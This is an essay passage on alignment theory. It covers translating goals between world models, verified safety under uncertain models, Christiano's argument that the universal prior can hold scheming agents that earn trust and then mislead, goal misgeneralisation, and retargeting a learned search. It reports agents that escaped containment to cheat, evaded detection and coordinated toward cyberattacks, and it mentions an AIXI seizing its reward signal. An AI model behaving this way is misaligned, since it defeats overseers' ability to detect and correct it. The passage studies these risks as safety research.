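Trees are an easier case because examining one tree provides information about others, so even an alien with a very different model would probably recognise the pattern. But the AI must also have a goal that refers to the pattern. An AI that has a concept of happiness might still pursue smiling faces instead. *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* notes that people use the name "pointers problem" for several related problems. Part of the answer should arguably be left to the person concerned. Someone who stops believing in ghosts might start to care about the memory of the dead or might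 stop caring, and no general rule for translating goals between models can settle that for them.

### When a better model replaces the old one

An AI that keeps learning will eventually replace its own model, and then the same difficulty arises within a single agent. For example, its first model of the tank might have one variable, "hotness", which the goal is to raise by 40 units. A better model distinguishes the temperature of the water from the amount of heat in it. In a tank of water the two rise together, so "raise the temperature by 40°C" and "add the heat that 40°C requires in water" fit every past instruction equally well.

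Now someone fills the tank with the same mass of an oil that needs half as much heat per degree. Starting at 20°C, the oil reaches 60°C under the first translation. Under the second, it warms by 80°C, to 100°C. The old goal does not determine which translation is right, because whoever wrote it had never needed to distinguish them.

One can at least require the old variable to accurately summarize something in the new model. Dalrymple and colleagues give such a condition for models based on physics, requiring the simpler model to allow whatever the detailed laws produce next. This would exclude variables that correspond to nothing. But temperature and heat are both real physical quantities, so we can't tell from good predictions which of them the goal was about.

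An advantage of the explicit design is that a mismatch between the goal and the new model is visible. If a goal mentions "hotness" and the new model has no such variable, the program can stop and request clarification. A learned policy would keep acting on some mixture of the two quantities, and people might not notice the problem until the oil boiled.

### Proofs about a model that may be wrong

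The checker approved 20 minutes of heating on the assumption that each minute adds 2°C. If the heater actually adds 2.5°C a minute, the water reaches 70°C. The proof's reasoning is still valid, but it relies on the wrong heating rate. Real systems have failed for the same reason. Dalrymple and colleagues report that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, which the proofs did not cover.

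They first answer that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the heater adds between 1.5°C and 2.5°C a minute, the checker can require the plan to be safe for every rate in that range. The longest plan that passes then heats the water for 18 minutes and leaves it between 47°C and 65°C. The system is allowed to do less as the range widens, and if a single minute might add 50°C, it isn't allowed to heat the water at all.

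The guarantee can also allow for a small chance of error. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof about n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this lower bound is about 99% for 10 steps but only 37% for 1,000. A 99% bound for 1,000 steps requires an ε of about 0.00001, which someone has to justify.

Another reply is that if an AI system can reliably carry out a complicated plan against humanity, it must be possible to model the world accurately enough for that plan, and so accurately enough for a verifier. The last step is too quick, because the AI needs to understand only one weakness it can exploit, while a verifier has to account for all of them. The AI's model may also be accurate without being in a form people can read.

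Their last reply is the most convincing. Every strategy for making AI safe depends on assumptions about the world that could be wrong, and a world model writes them down so people can examine them. The system can also compare its observations with the model while it runs and switch to a simple backup controller when they don't match. The model could still be wrong, but so could the assumptions behind a method based on testing, which usually go unwritten.

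The top level of Dalrymple and colleagues' scale is for specifications that hold in all possible worlds and so need no world model. Logicians quantify over models this way, and it suits claims about a program's inputs and outputs, such as "the list comes out sorted". "Nobody gets scalded" can't hold in all possible worlds, because in some of them someone gets scalded whatever the heater does.

### Hypotheses that contain agents

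A designer who can't write a good model might let the agent consider every program, as AIXI does. Nobody has read all these programs, though, and some of them may contain agents of their own. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that this makes the universal prior, also known as the Solomonoff prior, unsafe to rely on for important decisions. The argument runs as follows:

1. Some very short programs compute whole universes with simple laws, and keep running long enough for intelligent beings to evolve there.
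2. These beings could work out that somewhere a reasoner is using the universal prior to make important decisions.
3. They could write the data that the reasoner observes in some conspicuous place in their universe. The program that computes their universe and reads out that place is then one of the reasoner's hypotheses.
4. They could write correct data for as long as it takes to gain the reasoner's trust, then write whatever would make it act in their interests.

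The ordinary hypothesis also has to specify the laws of a universe and where in it to find the data. Suppose this takes 1,000 bits, and the program with the scheming beings takes 990 because they chose a place that is easy to describe. The shorter program then has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the weight, and no observation changes that ratio as long as both programs predict perfectly.

The lengths are invented, and nobody knows which hypothesis would be shorter. The beings would also have to know what the reasoner sees, which may require enormous computations. Groups with different aims might work against one another. Nobody can run AIXI, so nobody has observed this failure. It is still awkward for AIXI as an ideal, because more data or computing power would not remove it.

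One defence is for the agent to act only when all the leading hypotheses agree, and otherwise to ask a person. Suppose there are eight hypotheses, each makes definite predictions, and one is true. Each answer refutes at least one false hypothesis, so the agent asks at most seven questions. A scheming hypothesis can never mislead the agent, since any false prediction would contradict the true hypothesis and lead to a question. But the true hypothesis has to be on the list, which, with the lengths above, means including hypotheses with about a thousandth of the favourite's weight.

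The defence is harder to apply to deep learning, where training adjusts one network step by step and ends with a single model, usually whichever well-performing one is easiest to find, so there are no rival models to compare. Some researchers reply that any system able to do science must itself consider the hypotheses a human scientist would consider. Others answer that evolution never compared scientific theories but still produced people who do. If training works like that, the comparison happens inside the finished network, where the designers can't see it.

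People who study ideal agents have suggested removing the schemers' advantage. A reasoner with limited computing power may rely on an opaque hypothesis because the hypothesis computes logical facts the reasoner hasn't worked out. If the reasoner could learn those facts, it would no longer need the hypothesis. Learning them is probably possible in principle, but it may take unreasonably long, and it conflicts with the aim of making the reasoner efficient.

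Scientist AI also averages over theories, so the argument applies to it. Bengio and colleagues expect its prior to favour honest theories without hidden agendas, which is plausible if an agenda takes extra bits to describe. But in Christiano's argument an agenda takes no extra bits, because the beings and their aims develop from simple laws.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) summarises the newer safety case. The training teaches the system to distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", and never rewards it for what its answers cause. To do serious harm, the system would have to be dishonest in a coordinated way across many answers, and nothing in the training encourages this. This is a good answer to the worry that training creates a motive to deceive, but a scheming hypothesis needs no such motive, because it gains weight by being short and predicting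 well. The safety case holds only under stated conditions, so any condition on the hypotheses' starting weights deserves close attention.

### Values without complete worlds

The pointers problem assumes that utility is a function of how the world is. In the standard picture, the agent has a set of complete possible worlds and a utility for each. Demski argues in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* that a rational agent needs neither, and he regards this view as close to ordinary expected utility theory.

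The alternative comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. The agent assigns probabilities and values to events, such as "it rains tomorrow", and the values have to average correctly. If A and B can't both happen, the value of "A or B" is

(P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)) / (P(A) + P(B)).

If A has probability 0.2 and value 10, and B has probability 0.6 and value 2, then "A or B" has value (2 + 1.2)/0.8 = 4. The agent can later divide A into two equally likely cases worth 14 and 6, whose average is still 10. It never has to reach a complete description of a world.

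The button in the procrastination paradox illustrates the benefit. Suppose a history of the world is worth 1 if somebody ever presses the button and 0 if nobody does. No program can compute this value from the history, because it would have to read the entire infinite history before returning 0. An agent can still value the event "somebody presses the button", estimate its probability and act sensibly.

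This suits agents like logical inductors, which give probabilities to sentences without listing any worlds. It also makes a change of model less drastic, since new distinctions subdivide old events. But the averaging rule doesn't determine the values of the new, smaller events. The two cases of A could also be worth 20 and 0, just as the goal about hotness could become one about heat or one about temperature. An AI acting for someone else would still have to find out what that person's events refer to.

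### Learned policies and unstated goals

Learned policies have been more practical, because a developer who can't define harmful advice can still collect examples of it and train a network to avoid them. They have also progressed faster. In a comment on *Modeling versus Implementation*, someone who had written about MIRI's research says the institute gave up its work on reliable agents largely because that work was slow while systems based on language models were advancing quickly. Even Dalrymple, who set out to train specialised systems for verification, decided to wait for general-purpose ones.

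The main objection is that training can instil a goal that nobody chose. Bengio and colleagues distinguish two ways this can happen. In goal misspecification, the designers ask for the wrong thing or for something with a loophole. In goal misgeneralisation, they ask for the right thing, but the system learns a different goal that produced the same behaviour in training.

Suppose a network learns to heat the water tank in homes where everyone takes a bath at seven. "Have hot water when people want it" and "have hot water at seven" earn the same reward in training, so the network could learn either one. The two goals lead to different behaviour when a family changes its routine. An explicit goal can be misspecified just as easily as a learned one, and an example would be an AIXI that seized control of its own reward signal. Misgeneralisation is specific to learned goals, because a goal that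 someone wrote down doesn't change between training and use.

*Agents Over Cartesian World Models* predicts that many training methods will produce systems that search explicitly for ways to achieve a goal. If so, developers who choose the implicit design may still end up with an explicit-model strategy, with a model and a goal that they did not write and can't easily read.

In September 2026, Bengio wrote in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that AI agents had recently escaped their containment to cheat at assigned tasks, tried to avoid detection, and coordinated towards goals nobody had specified, such as launching cyberattacks. These incidents are strong evidence that training can lead to behaviour no one asked for, but weaker evidence about the cause, because the same behaviour could come from a stored goal that drives a search or from many separate habits. Anyone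 who wants to repair such a system needs to know which of these caused the behaviour.

### Redirecting a learned search

Wentworth has also proposed a middle way, in which training produces the system and engineers then change its goal. They would find the search process inside the network, locate the part that specifies its target, and replace that target with one of their own. They would not have to write a world model or a planner.

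The example of the three agents and two corridors shows when this could work. An engineer could send the agent with an explicit model, or the one with a successor representation, to room 2 by raising its stored reward for that room. The agent with stored action values has no stored reward for the room, so the engineer would have to work out the route by hand and change the value of each action along it.

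The proposal therefore depends on several findings about the inside of a learned system:

- It contains a search that works for many targets, including ones it never had in training.
- It stores the target separately from the search.
- It has an internal concept that matches what the designers want, and they can identify it.
- No other part of it pursues the old goal.

The Sokoban network supports part of the first, since it forms plans that control its moves. But an engineer who alters a plan is choosing the network's moves, whereas redirecting the search would mean changing the goal and letting the network plan the moves itself. The extraction theorem doesn't help, because it doesn't locate any part that an engineer could alter.

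However, the network would need only a separate goal, not a separate world model. Flint's mixed agent has no separate world model, but an engineer could still replace the rule it uses to score plans.

The third finding is the pointers problem again, this time inside the network. It may be easier there, since the network has probably learned many human concepts from its training data. Choosing a slightly wrong concept could still be harmful, because a powerful search will find the cases where it differs from the intended one. In the discussion of *Modeling versus Implementation*, one reader hoped that an AI which knew its goal was imperfect would use its intelligence to improve it. Wyeth did not think this immediately solved the problem. The reader agreed that the goal would have to improve before the AI or its successors did drastic harm by pursuing the current version.
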